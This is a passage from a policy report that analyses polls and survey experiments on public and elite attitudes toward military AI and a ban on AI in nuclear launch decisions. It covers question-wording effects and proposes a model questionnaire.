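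This comparison is the best public evidence that support for a general norm overstates opposition to particular systems. That matters here because a ban on AI in nuclear decisions would apply to systems. If pollsters asked only whether humans should decide on nuclear use, a very high share of people would probably say yes, but some of them might still accept a system that violated this principle if it were described to them.

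#### Who supports military AI

Jungherr and colleagues averaged the six ratings into one index and tested which other attitudes were associated with it. The belief that AI benefits society had the strongest association, with each extra point on that scale corresponding to 0.45 points more support when the other attitudes were held equal. Two people who rate the benefits at 2 and 6 would therefore differ by about 1.8 points, more than twice the gap between the British and Chinese averages. Hawkishness came next, at 0.17. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the rest was among people within each country.

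Two results surprised Jungherr and colleagues. First, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, by 0.10 points for each point of perceived risk. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may believe their country shouldn't leave a powerful and dangerous technology to rivals, or that some people see AI as important in both good and bad ways. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. Second, principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no relation to the index (−0.01). It was related only to views of the automatic system, which people one standard deviation more opposed than average rated 0.17 points lower. A comparable difference in belief in AI's benefits went with ratings 0.74 points higher.

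If attitudes to nuclear AI work the same way, a public that comes to like AI more in daily life would also become more relaxed about AI in nuclear command. This is very uncertain, because the study didn't cover nuclear weapons, and a survey at one point in time can't show which attitude causes the other.

About 12% of the sample rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". In France, 28.5% chose it for all six, compared with 6.6% in China. People with stronger principled objections were more likely to be in this group, so the averages in the table probably slightly overstate public acceptance. Comparisons between countries are also approximate, because tests showed that people in different countries may not use the scale in the same way.

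### Polls on lethal decisions and autonomous weapons

In February 2026, Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% said AI was "not yet reliable enough" for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

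The two figures support a ban in different ways. "Always" expresses a principle that better software would not change, but "not yet" refers only to the present, so some of the 75% would presumably drop their objection if AI became reliable. The same poll found 49% in favor of researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, which is roughly what a cautious government would do while waiting for AI to improve.

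The poll took place during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which wanted to keep its AI out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. ITIF found that 53% thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict such uses, while 29% thought they must give the military full access. A YouGov poll in March found a similar split, 44% to 25%, with Democrats and Republicans on opposite sides. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) dates from the same weeks. Letting a company refuse a customer is a much weaker measure than a legal ban, and a voter could support it out of respect for private business.

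A national poll on AI that Quinnipiac University (2026) released on March 30 found that Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that this concern extended to military use. Like the ITIF poll, it covered military use of AI in general, and nuclear command was at most a small part of what respondents had in mind.

An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC asked a still broader question, about AI as a whole, at a time when many people were worried about their jobs and about powerful models escaping control. About 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The result shows that human control is popular, but it shows little about where in a nuclear decision people would insist on it.

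Polls find less opposition to AI in weapons than to AI in decisions. *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (Axios, 2025) reports a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 Americans in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it. Support grew when the question supposed that rivals were building them first. Gallup also found that many Americans saw promise in AI for detecting military threats, a view compatible with opposing AI weapons. That finding is the closest any of these polls comes to early warning.

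The Ipsos polls of 2017 and 2018 are older but cover more of the nuclear-armed states. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) lists 26 countries in the second round, including Russia, India and Israel. According to Amnesty International, 60% of respondents in China, 59% in Russia and 52% in the United States opposed autonomous weapons. Shortly before, the Russian and American governments had indicated that they would not support negotiations on a treaty, despite majority opposition to the weapons among their citizens.

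The Chinese figure is hard to reconcile with the nine-country study, where Chinese respondents gave the automatic defense system the second-highest rating. Attitudes may have changed in the seven years between the surveys. The questions also differed. Ipsos asked in 2018 about autonomous weapons in general, while the later survey described one defensive use. Nobody asked the same people both questions, so no one knows how much each difference contributed.

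People can also oppose autonomous weapons without wanting a treaty against them. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland has asked voters directly about such a treaty, so its results are more useful than the Ipsos figures for measuring support for a ban, though its question also leaves out nuclear weapons.

### Would people object more to AI in a nuclear launch?

Of these poll questions, ITIF's is the most relevant to nuclear launch, because a nuclear strike is a use of lethal force. Anyone who thinks a human should "always" make the final decision before "any" such use implicitly holds that view about nuclear weapons. If respondents are consistent, at least 79% of American adults want a human to make the final decision on nuclear use. A direct question would probably get a higher figure, because some of the other 21% may accept a drone that fires on its own and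 still want a person to decide on nuclear war.

Higher stakes are the obvious reason to expect that. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, compared with 34% for climate change. A battlefield robot's mistake could kill the people near it, but a mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions. The practitioners in IST's survey drew this distinction strongly. The public might separate the two cases less sharply, since 79% already want a human to make every lethal decision, compared with 56% of the practitioners.

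Higher stakes can make people more accepting of nuclear strikes. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which people who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. Participants appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it as a lesser evil when the alternative was an attack that would kill millions.

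These experiments concerned nuclear use without AI, but they show how far support for a firm principle can fall when people consider a specific scenario. In another survey, 83% of Americans said it should never be legally permissible to launch another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans, Especially Those with Military Training, Want Stronger Nuclear Safeguards, Presidential Accountability*. About as many want a human to make every lethal decision, and that support could also weaken if a question described a worse alternative. A poll that described the president as dead and missiles on their way might find much less support for waiting for a human than the 79% suggests.

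Deterrence is the main reason people might give for accepting automation. University of Maryland (2019) found that at least eight in ten people in both parties wanted a retaliatory force destructive enough that no country could see an advantage in attacking. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Majority in US Want to Learn More About Nuclear Policy*, 88% of Americans who said they were familiar with nuclear deterrence thought it had been effective. Among those unfamiliar with it, 56% thought so after reading an explanation.

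Someone who believes in deterrence and fears a first strike that would kill the country's leaders or destroy its missiles could conclude, as Lowther and McGiffin do, that retaliation should be automatic. The polls don't measure how many people would go that far. A complete ban on AI launch decisions is compatible with an assured ability to retaliate, provided that the submarines survive and someone with authority is alive to order them to fire. The appeal of automation depends on doubting one of those conditions, and most respondents have probably never considered either.

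The inference is weakest for the broader rules, a ban on AI advice and a total ban. The nine-country study asked about rough non-nuclear equivalents of the uses these bans would cover. Americans rated AI that suggests attack options 4.83 and AI that reads satellite images 5.22, both on the approving side of the scale. Applied to nuclear weapons, those ratings would predict that most Americans would tolerate AI in planning and warning, and that few would support keeping it out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) altogether.

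But an error in nuclear early warning could start a war, while an error in the satellite example means a missed supply route. People who accept the first use of AI were not asked about the second. The public's view of AI in early warning could therefore fall anywhere between the optimism Gallup found about threat detection and the alarm that Saltini's scenario was meant to cause. Opposition to AI launch decisions can be inferred with reasonable confidence from the general principle, but pollsters would have to measure opposition to AI warnings or advice in nuclear command.

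## How question wording changes the answer

In March 2026 the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,200 American adults several questions about AI and killing in war. It found that 75% agreed that lethal decisions need human judgment, and 73% wanted military policy to require a human operator's approval. But only 57% rejected letting AI weapons decide on their own when to kill. The same people answered every question, so neither the date nor the choice of respondents can explain the 18-point gap. Results of the first public poll on banning AI from nuclear decisions could vary by a similar amount depending on the wording.

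### Three majorities in one poll

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit, commissioned the poll. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) gives the exact questions and the weighted number of people who chose each answer. The table counts everyone who favored human control, whichever answer expressed that view.

| Question | Answers offered | For human control | Against | Unsure | Share of all | Share without the unsure |
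|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal decisions should involve "meaningful human judgment" | Agree or disagree | 1,661 | 233 | 306 | 75% | 88% |
| Require an operator's approval before an AI system kills | Support or oppose | 1,589 | 285 | 326 | 72% | 85% |
| Military policy should require that approval | Yes or no | 1,605 | 276 | 319 | 73% | 85% |
| AI weapons should "ever be allowed to decide on their own" | Agree or disagree | 1,250 | 632 | 319 | 57% | 66% |

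The two questions about an operator's approval are nearly identical, and the results differ by only 16 people. Leaving out unsure respondents raises every figure by 9 to 13 points, so ARI could truthfully have advertised 88% instead of 75%. Leaving them out doesn't close the gap between the questions, because about the same number of people were unsure each time.

The answer choices for the last question don't fit its wording. Morning Consult asked a yes-or-no question, "Do you believe AI weapons should ever be allowed" to make this decision, and offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree." Read literally, "agree" means that such weapons should be allowed. But the question ends with the words "without a human making the final decision," so a hurried respondent who had just endorsed human judgment might have clicked "agree" to endorse it again and been counted as a supporter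 of autonomous killing.

The word "ever" also makes the question stricter than the others. Someone might want human judgment in war as a rule but let a ship's defenses fire at incoming missiles automatically. That person could consistently agree with the statement about judgment and accept that AI weapons should sometimes decide alone. The statement about judgment is easy to accept because it rules out only leaving decisions "entirely" to AI, so even people who want AI to do most of the work can agree with it.

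A third possibility is that some people agree with any statement a pollster gives them. The counts put a rough upper limit on this group of 411 people, or 19% of the sample. That limit assumes that the two agree-disagree questions were exact opposites, that the same people were unsure both times, and that automatic agreement caused every inconsistency. Under those assumptions, everyone who disagreed with either statement gave a real opinion, with 1,250 people for human control and 233 against, and the rest of those who gave an answer agreed with both statements out of habit. Among people with real opinions, 84% would favor human control, almost the same as the 85% on the two approval questions.

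The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that 57% understates support for human control. Some of the 411 presumably held the consistent view about missile defenses, and people can also say "yes" or "support" out of habit. ARI's press release did not mention the problem. Rocco (2026) led with the 75% in *New Poll* and left out the 57%.

### What a gap between two figures can show

The best way to measure a wording effect is a split-sample experiment, in which the pollster randomly assigns different wordings to different groups. The groups differ only by chance, so a large enough difference in their answers must come from the wording. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* describes an older survey of 2,000 American adults that tested the statement that a technology requires "careful management." One random group read about AI, another about robots and another about both. In each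 group, between 81% and 84% agreed. Each group had about 660 people, so a gap of up to 4 points could easily arise by chance. Changing the name of the technology therefore made no detectable difference.

So some changes in wording don't matter. But the experiment can't show how many people agreed automatically, because all three statements pointed in the same direction. Measuring that would have required one group to read that AI does not need careful management.

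ARI's poll allows a weaker kind of comparison. Everyone answered all of its questions, so differences in sample or date can't explain differences between the answers. But earlier questions may have affected later answers, and the questions may have differed in substance as well as wording.

Comparing separate polls gives even weaker evidence that wording matters. In spring 2025, 48% of Americans told Gallup that they opposed developing AI weapons. That summer, 74% told the University of Maryland that they favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. The polls differed in their questions, samples and dates, in what respondents had read beforehand, and in how they treated people without an opinion, so we can't tell how much each difference contributed to the 26-point gap.

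Most of the evidence on how wording affects answers about military AI comes from comparisons within one survey. These can show the direction of a wording effect in the general public, but they are a poor guide to its size in a question about nuclear weapons, where people may hold firmer views.

### Agreeing with a statement

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a survey statement regardless of its content. Agreeing takes less effort than thinking of objections, and it can feel more polite. Statements also usually describe something attractive without mentioning its drawbacks or what it would replace. Acquiescence should matter most on subjects people have rarely thought about, which for nearly everyone includes nuclear command.

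AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows the pattern this could produce. The institute asked 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026, whether they agreed or disagreed with three statements about controlling AI. Of the respondents, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", 84% that Congress should address the risk of losing control, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

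The same voters gave less support to eight specific proposals that came with arguments from supporters and critics. Support ranged from 55% for working with other countries on safety standards to 71% for a bill requiring safety tests. Even the least popular statement had more support than the most popular proposal. Some of that difference must be real, because a general aim is easier to like than a bill and the arguments against the proposals will have put some people off. The survey can't separate these causes from acquiescence.

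A single statement can also combine two claims. The item about Congress combines the claim that there is a "serious risk" of losing control of AI with the claim that Congress should ensure that someone addresses it. A voter who thinks the risk is small but wants Congress to look into it cannot answer accurately. ARI's poll had a similar problem when it asked about safeguards against mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons together. About 66% said yes, but it is unclear which use they had in mind.

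If a poll asked people whether they agree that "AI should never launch nuclear weapons," a very large share would almost certainly say yes, but an unknown part of that share would be due to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Pollsters can avoid most of this problem by asking who should decide whether to launch and offering several answers.

### Choosing between two options

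A forced-choice question makes respondents pick between alternatives. This removes the temptation simply to agree, but it makes the result depend on which alternatives the question includes.

Fox News polled 1,001 registered voters on March 20–23, 2026, two weeks after ARI's poll. In the Fox poll, 93% said that a human should have to make the final decision when the military is considering a strike that could kill people, and 7% said that AI systems alone should have the final say. The 93% is 20 points higher than the 73% in ARI's poll who wanted military policy to require an operator's approval. The two Fox figures add up to 100%, so they include no unsure respondents. Excluding unsure respondents from ARI's poll raises its 73% to 85%, so the treatment of undecided people could account for 12 of the 20 points. The remaining 8 could come from the wording, Fox's use of phone interviewers for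 most respondents, or the difference between voters and all adults.

The Fox question also offered an extreme alternative, in which AI "alone" would have the final say over a strike. Few people want that, and some of the 93% may have been rejecting it more than demanding a strict rule. In the same poll, nearly two-thirds of voters were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons, while about four in ten were comfortable. So more than a quarter of all voters must have been comfortable with autonomous weapons and also wanted a human to make the final decision. They may have imagined weapons that need human approval before firing, which most specialists would not call autonomous.

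The AI Policy Institute asked two questions that described a ban in almost the same words but offered different alternatives. The ban would have made it illegal to build AI systems more powerful than existing ones until research had proved them safe. A similar pair of questions concerned building data centers in the respondent's community.

| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Unsure |
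|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or required safeguards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| No new data centers or data centers without AI rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| No new data centers or data centers with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% | 15% |

At least 42% of voters (63 minus 21) chose the temporary ban only when safeguards were not the alternative. They apparently preferred safeguards to a ban, and a ban to no regulation. Both 63% and 21% are legitimate results, but a headline that reports either as "support for a ban" should also name the alternative.

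The contrast is sharper with the statement about AI smarter than humans. In that case, 82% supported something close to the temporary ban, with no building until companies can demonstrate control. The wording differed, since "smarter than humans" sounds further away than "more powerful than those currently in existence", and the statement did not mention making anything illegal. Still, support for similar demands ranged from 21% to 82% among the same 1,007 people on the same two days.

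A poll on nuclear AI could easily repeat this. If the only alternative to a ban on AI in launch decisions were "no rules", the ban would probably win by a huge margin. If the alternative were "require a human to approve every launch", many people would choose that, although it would also keep AI from launching anything by itself. Their answers would look like opposition to a ban they actually want, so the options need to be mutually exclusive.

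The AI Policy Institute also compared eight ways of asking about federal oversight of advanced AI, using five forced choices and three support-or-oppose questions. Support ranged from 59% for national-security testing to 78% for mandatory safeguards when the alternative was no regulation. The institute reasonably concludes that support holds up across different wordings, since oversight led by at least five to two in every version. But this doesn't show that any one figure is right, because the institute also chose the alternatives. The "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users, and a milder option, such as relying on existing law, might have attracted more people.

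The institute says it used split-sample experiments for some of its framings. Its published results mark questions that went to only some respondents, and none of these eight is marked. Everyone therefore appears to have answered all eight, which would make this a comparison between answers from the same people. Voters had also read about required safeguards just before they chose between the temporary ban and no regulation, so some may have had the safeguards in mind when they picked the ban.

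### Hearing the arguments first

Most polls collect opinions that people form in a few seconds. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people a briefing and strongly worded arguments on both sides before it asks for a decision. Experts from each side review the text. This process might weaken support among people who had not thought of the objections. It can also strengthen support by answering objections or explaining a danger that people had not considered, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict.

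The program's proposed treaty on lethal autonomous weapons comes closest in these polls to a direct question about banning a military use of AI. In substance, it is a human-approval rule with enforcement. Weapons could still use AI to find and lock onto a target, but a person would have to decide whether to fire. A UN agency would inspect members' weapons systems, and member states would pressure countries that stayed out.

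*Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults from opt-in panels, conducted between July 30 and August 7, 2025. Respondents read arguments for and against a treaty on AI weapons. One argument against it was that AI weapons could be more accurate than soldiers and that countries outside the treaty would gain an advantage, which 60% found convincing. Another was that existing law already forbids weapons that cannot tell civilians from military targets, which 64% found convincing. The arguments in favor convinced more people. The warning that thousands of drones could attack a city convinced 81%, and the argument that nobody can know how such weapons will behave until armies use them convinced 74%.

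At the end, 74% favored the treaty and 26% opposed it. At least 45% of respondents must have found both the warning about drones and the argument that existing law is enough convincing (81 plus 64, minus 100). So finding an argument "convincing" doesn't mean changing sides, and for many people it seems to mean only that the argument is reasonable.

Some of the support for the treaty in the final vote was reluctant. Just before voting, respondents rated the treaty from 0 to 10, with 5 labeled "just tolerable." Only 66% gave it 6 or more, so at least 8% of the sample voted for a treaty they had rated as just tolerable or worse. Hardly anyone skipped the final question, which had no visible "not sure" option. Among independents, 63% voted for the treaty, but only half rated it above 5.

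The design also slightly favors the treaty's supporters by giving them the first and last word. People read an argument for the treaty, then two against, then a reply in its favor. No randomly chosen group voted before reading anything, so nobody knows whether the arguments raised or lowered support, or by how much.

The Program for Public Consultation's 2024 survey found higher support, with 81% of 3,610 registered voters in favor of an almost identically worded treaty. The program's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that support "declined a little." Support may have fallen, but the 2025 survey also included adults who were not registered to vote, and the two surveys used different suppliers and panels.

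Elsewhere in the questionnaire, support for testing AI programs in advance, auditing them and disclosing their training data moved by only 1 or 2 points, so a change in the sample did not lower support across the board. Republicans became 8 to 10 points more favorable to those three proposals and Democrats 4 to 7 points less favorable, shifts that roughly canceled out. On the weapons treaty, Democratic support fell from 85% to 77%, while Republican support went from 77% to 75%. This suggests that something about weapons in particular kept Republican support from rising. But these figures come from two different samples, so the 7-point fall should not be attributed to any argument.

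### If rivals build them first

Gallup's 2025 survey asked people about developing AI weapons, then asked them to suppose that other nations had developed such weapons first. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that support rose from 39% to 53% and opposition fell from 48% to 32%. Axios reports that the share of strong supporters rose by 13 points to 25%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase in support.

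Seven years earlier, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, ran a similar test. In August 2018 it asked 2,000 adult internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare, and 30% said yes, 39% said no and 32% were unsure. When asked what should happen if adversaries were already developing it, 45% said yes and 25% said no. Support rose by 15 points between the two questions, compared with 14 points in the 2025 survey. The undecided share hardly changed in either survey, so the net shift was from opposition to support.

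The levels of support in the two surveys are not comparable, because Brookings weighted its respondents to match internet users and asked about warfare in general. The similar size of the shifts is more informative, since each pollster measured its shift within one sample. Some of each shift probably reflects suggestion, because people who hear a question repeated with one added condition can guess that the condition ought to matter. Giving each half of the sample a different version of the question would have avoided this. Gallup ran another survey of 3,152 adults in June 2026, but its summary, *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), gives no new figures on weapons.

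Respondents who change their answer when a question mentions a rival's weapons may be thinking clearly rather than just reacting to the wording, since a rival's weapons are a reason to reconsider one's own. That reason applies much less clearly to nuclear launch. An army facing drones that react in milliseconds might need drones that react as fast. But an adversary's automated launch system makes an accidental war more likely whether or not the United States builds one too, and it could increase demand for a treaty. A poll that mentioned Russia or China automating its launch decisions might therefore shift opinion in either direction.

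### Naming a benefit

Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) gives the full wording of the question behind the Heartland Institute's finding that 35% of young voters would let AI control the world's largest militaries. The question began with the statement that military conflicts "continue to rage around the world, including in Ukraine." It then asked whether, if AI continued to improve, respondents would support giving an advanced system this authority "with the express purpose of reducing the number of people who die from war."

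That wording makes the proposal more attractive in three ways. It reminds people of a problem that human leaders have failed to solve. It sets aside doubts about current AI by assuming the technology gets better. And it names a purpose that hardly anyone opposes, but leaves open whether AI would achieve it. The question itself also used only "would you support", and "oppose" appeared only in the answer options.

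Even so, 56% of respondents were opposed (40% of all respondents strongly), and 9% were unsure. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* describes a survey of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, conducted between October 31 and November 2, 2025, so the sample does not represent all young Americans. The opposition is more impressive than the support because it held up despite wording that was designed, or at least likely, to weaken it.

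Nobody saw a version of the question without the stated benefit, so its effect on support is unknown. The survey's other two AI questions opened with complaints about human institutions and did not promise to save lives. In one, 41% supported letting AI control most public policy decisions, and in the other, 36% supported letting it determine individual rights. The military proposal was no more popular than these, even though it mentioned fewer deaths. It might have been much less popular without that promise, or all three figures may mainly reflect a group of young voters who like the idea of AI in charge.

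A poll question about AI in nuclear decisions could mention a benefit of either automation or a ban. Adding "to make sure the United States can respond if an attack kills the president" would raise support for automation, while adding "to prevent an accidental nuclear war" would raise support for a ban. Both are real arguments, but a pollster who includes only one is measuring how persuasive that argument is.

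### Research or deployment

When a poll asks about "developing" AI weapons, respondents have to decide whether that includes studying them, building a few or using them in battle. People who would allow only study can reasonably answer either way.

Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), conducted for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, distinguished between researching AI-controlled weapons and deploying them. It found that 21% wanted to develop and deploy them, 49% wanted to research but not deploy them, and 13% opposed any research. Later in the survey, 71% agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons, to understand them and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. That is close to the 70% in the first two groups combined. The agree-disagree format seems to have changed nothing here, perhaps because most people already had a view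 that fit the statement.

Between 21% and 71% of Americans supported AI weapons in some sense, depending on the question. The range was a little narrower among Republicans, of whom 35% favored deployment and 79% agreed with research and development. Among the same group, 48% said the country must develop the weapons to stay ahead of adversaries, while 34% said they should be banned as too dangerous and unethical.

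The distinction applies to nuclear command. An engineer could test a warning classifier for years on recorded data without connecting it to anything an officer would see. Someone who opposes using such a system might welcome the tests, perhaps even as evidence for a ban. If a poll's only question is about AI "in" nuclear systems, its results can't show whether respondents object to testing or only to use.

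### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire below is a proposal written for this report, and no pollster has used it. It would need a random sample of about 3,000 adults and a trial run in which interviewers ask people what they think each question means. Everyone would first read three sentences: only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons; computers help detect attacks and pass on orders; and "AI" means computer systems that learn from data to make predictions, recommendations or decisions.

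1. **Who should make the decision to use a nuclear weapon?** A person, at the time. A computer system, under conditions that people set in advance. An AI system, using its own assessment. Not sure.

2. **Should US law forbid each of these uses of AI, allow it only under safety rules, or allow it without special rules?** Deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. Raising the alert level of nuclear forces without a person's approval. Recommending targets or strike options to the president. Analyzing data from warning satellites and radars. (Each use also has a "not sure" answer.)

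3. **Should the United States ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons?** Yes. No. Not sure. A random third of respondents would see only this question. Another third would first read that Russia and China had accepted the same ban, with inspections, and the rest that both countries had refused it.

4. **Which would you prefer?** A law that bans AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. A policy of human control that future presidents could change. No fixed rule, so that the military can decide. Not sure. A random half would first read one argument for a ban and one against it, in random order.

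5. **If tests showed that AI made fewer mistakes than people in this decision, would you still want to ban it?** Yes. No. Not sure. Only people who chose the law in question 4 would answer this.

Question 1 measures support for the norm without asking respondents to agree with a statement. It also distinguishes a decision made in the moment from a system like Perimeter, which acts on conditions that leaders have approved beforehand. Half the sample would see the answers in reverse order, to cancel out any tendency to pick the top one.

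Question 2 covers the four main uses of AI that a ban could restrict, in an order that varies by respondent. Someone who wants safeguards on AI warnings can say so instead of having to choose between a ban and nothing. Respondents who would forbid all four uses are the closest to supporting a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, although the list leaves out uses such as maintenance. The main measure of support for a ban would be the share of everyone who answered, including the unsure, who chose "forbid" for the launch decision.

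Questions 3 and 4 contain the experiments that the existing polls lack. With about 1,000 people in each group of question 3, a difference of 4 or 5 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, so an effect as large as the 14 points in Gallup's survey would be easy to detect. In question 4, comparison with a group given no arguments would show whether the arguments change people's answers. The argument for a ban would be that nobody can recall a missile launched because of a false warning. The argument against would be that an attack could kill everyone with the authority to respond, and that an enemy who knows retaliation is automatic may be less likely to attack.

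Question 4 deliberately includes alternatives that make it harder for a ban to win support. Many people who want a person to decide may be content with a policy, and if the only choices were a law or nothing, they would be counted as supporters of a law. Question 5 then separates people who would never accept AI in this decision from those who object only for now.

The pollster should decide how to interpret the results before collecting any. For instance, the rule might be to report that the public supports a ban only if a majority of all respondents forbid AI launch decisions in question 2 and choose the law in question 4, both with and without the arguments. If people chose a human decision in question 1 but preferred a policy to the law in question 4, the poll would show support for the norm but not for a ban. If support for a ban fell below half in question 3, when Russia and China refuse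 it, the accurate headline would be that the public supports a ban that other countries also accept.

Some weaknesses would remain. The opening sentences could affect every later answer, but respondents could hardly understand the questions without them. To check how much they matter, the pollster could give a random tenth of the sample a version without the definition of AI, though those roughly 300 answers would be harder to interpret. Thinking about four uses of AI in question 2 may also make people more worried or more relaxed by question 3, which would affect the overall level of support there but not the comparison among the random groups. Finally, people can't know how they would feel about any of this in a real crisis.

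## How the choice of respondents changes the answer

Two groups can respond differently to the same wording. In experiments published in January 2026, members of the British public thought an automated launch system would make an accidental nuclear strike much more likely, while members of parliament (MPs) saw almost no extra risk. Few studies compare officials or soldiers with the public this directly, and none included a question about banning AI from nuclear decisions. But they help show which differences between groups pollsters should expect, and which apparent differences probably have another cause.

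### A Russian threat, with and without a human

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports the British experiments on automated nuclear threats. The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin warns that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian troops in Estonia.

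The experiment randomly varied who would carry out this threat. Some people read that Putin would make the final decision. Others read that a computer would make it, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. Everyone read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, so that doubts about whether he meant it would not affect the comparison.

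Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO held back. They also said whether Britain should join the attack. The table shows how automation changed their answers.

| Answer | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060 people) | MPs, October 2024 (117 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
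| Chance that Russia carries out the threat | Up 12.3 points | Up | 38.5% to 39.1%, no reliable difference |
| Support for attacking anyway | Down; strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Down, but possibly by chance | Down about 9 points |
| Chance of accidental nuclear use | Up more than 13 points | Up | 26.3% to 28.2%, no reliable difference |

Both public samples came from the online panel Prolific, with quotas for sex, age and ethnicity. For the second survey, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automated system might let a person override it. That made the two threats more alike, and the effect on willingness to attack could no longer be distinguished from chance. YouGov recruited the MPs, who read this milder wording and saw both threats in random order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version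 of the paper, gives the MPs' average estimates and compares the sample's party makeup with that of the whole House of Commons. Labour members made up 67% of the sample and 61% of the House.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. That is possible, but the MPs put the chance of a mistaken Russian launch at about one in four even with Putin in control. They may instead have thought that a computer would add little to a danger that was already very high.

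The design could also explain part of the gap. An MP who had just given one estimate might have wanted to keep the next one consistent, whereas each member of the public saw only one of the two threats. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found this pressure to be small. The sample of MPs was also small, but it was large enough to detect a rise of less than 4 points in the perceived chance of nuclear use when Putin's warning changed from vague to explicit. A 13-point effect on accident risk would probably have shown up too.

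The MPs were less willing to defy Putin when a computer controlled the launch, although they did not think a launch was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can reason with a computer in a crisis, or may have thought they could more easily explain a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented automated threat.

#### What the experiments imply for a ban

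Fear of an accident is one of the main reasons people give for keeping AI out of launch decisions. If the results hold more widely, campaigners who rely on that fear may persuade voters more easily than legislators. But the MPs' reluctance to defy an automated threat gives them a different reason to want a treaty, because a rival with such a system could coerce their country. A government that hoped to coerce others this way would have a reason to oppose a treaty.

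These inferences could easily be wrong. The questions concerned an enemy's system, and a person might expect a Russian computer to malfunction but trust a British one. The scenario also had the computer respond to a conventional attack with a nuclear weapon, while most proposals for a "dead hand" would retaliate only after a nuclear strike. In the 2025 version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz propose a more direct test, which is to tell people that automated threats work and see whether their support for arms control rises or falls.

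The same paper cites a reason to think that polls of the public can stand in for polls of officials. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 experimental effects in paired samples of elites and ordinary citizens. The direction of the effect was the same in more than 98% of cases, and the size did not differ in almost 90%. But these experiments measured how much people's answers change when a researcher gives them new information. Other studies have found large gaps between elites and the public in baseline support for using nuclear weapons. A poll figure for support for a ban would also measure baseline opinion, so Kertzer's result gives little evidence that officials and the public would support a ban at similar rates.

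### Cadets and civilians take advice from a machine

A common worry about automation bias is that an officer will accept a false warning because a computer produced it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested whether future officers are more or less prone to this bias than civilians.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with seven or ten seconds in each to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was correct and whether to describe its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

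The comparison group was 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. Kahn and colleagues kept only those aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

In the easier rounds, where people could check the aircraft for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Counting only the rounds in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that a cadet had an 8.3% chance of following the advice and a civilian an 18.2% chance, after adjusting for sex, age, AI background, beliefs about AI and practice scores.

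The cadets also paid more attention than civilians did to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when it was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it was still in training. For civilians, the figures were nearly the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

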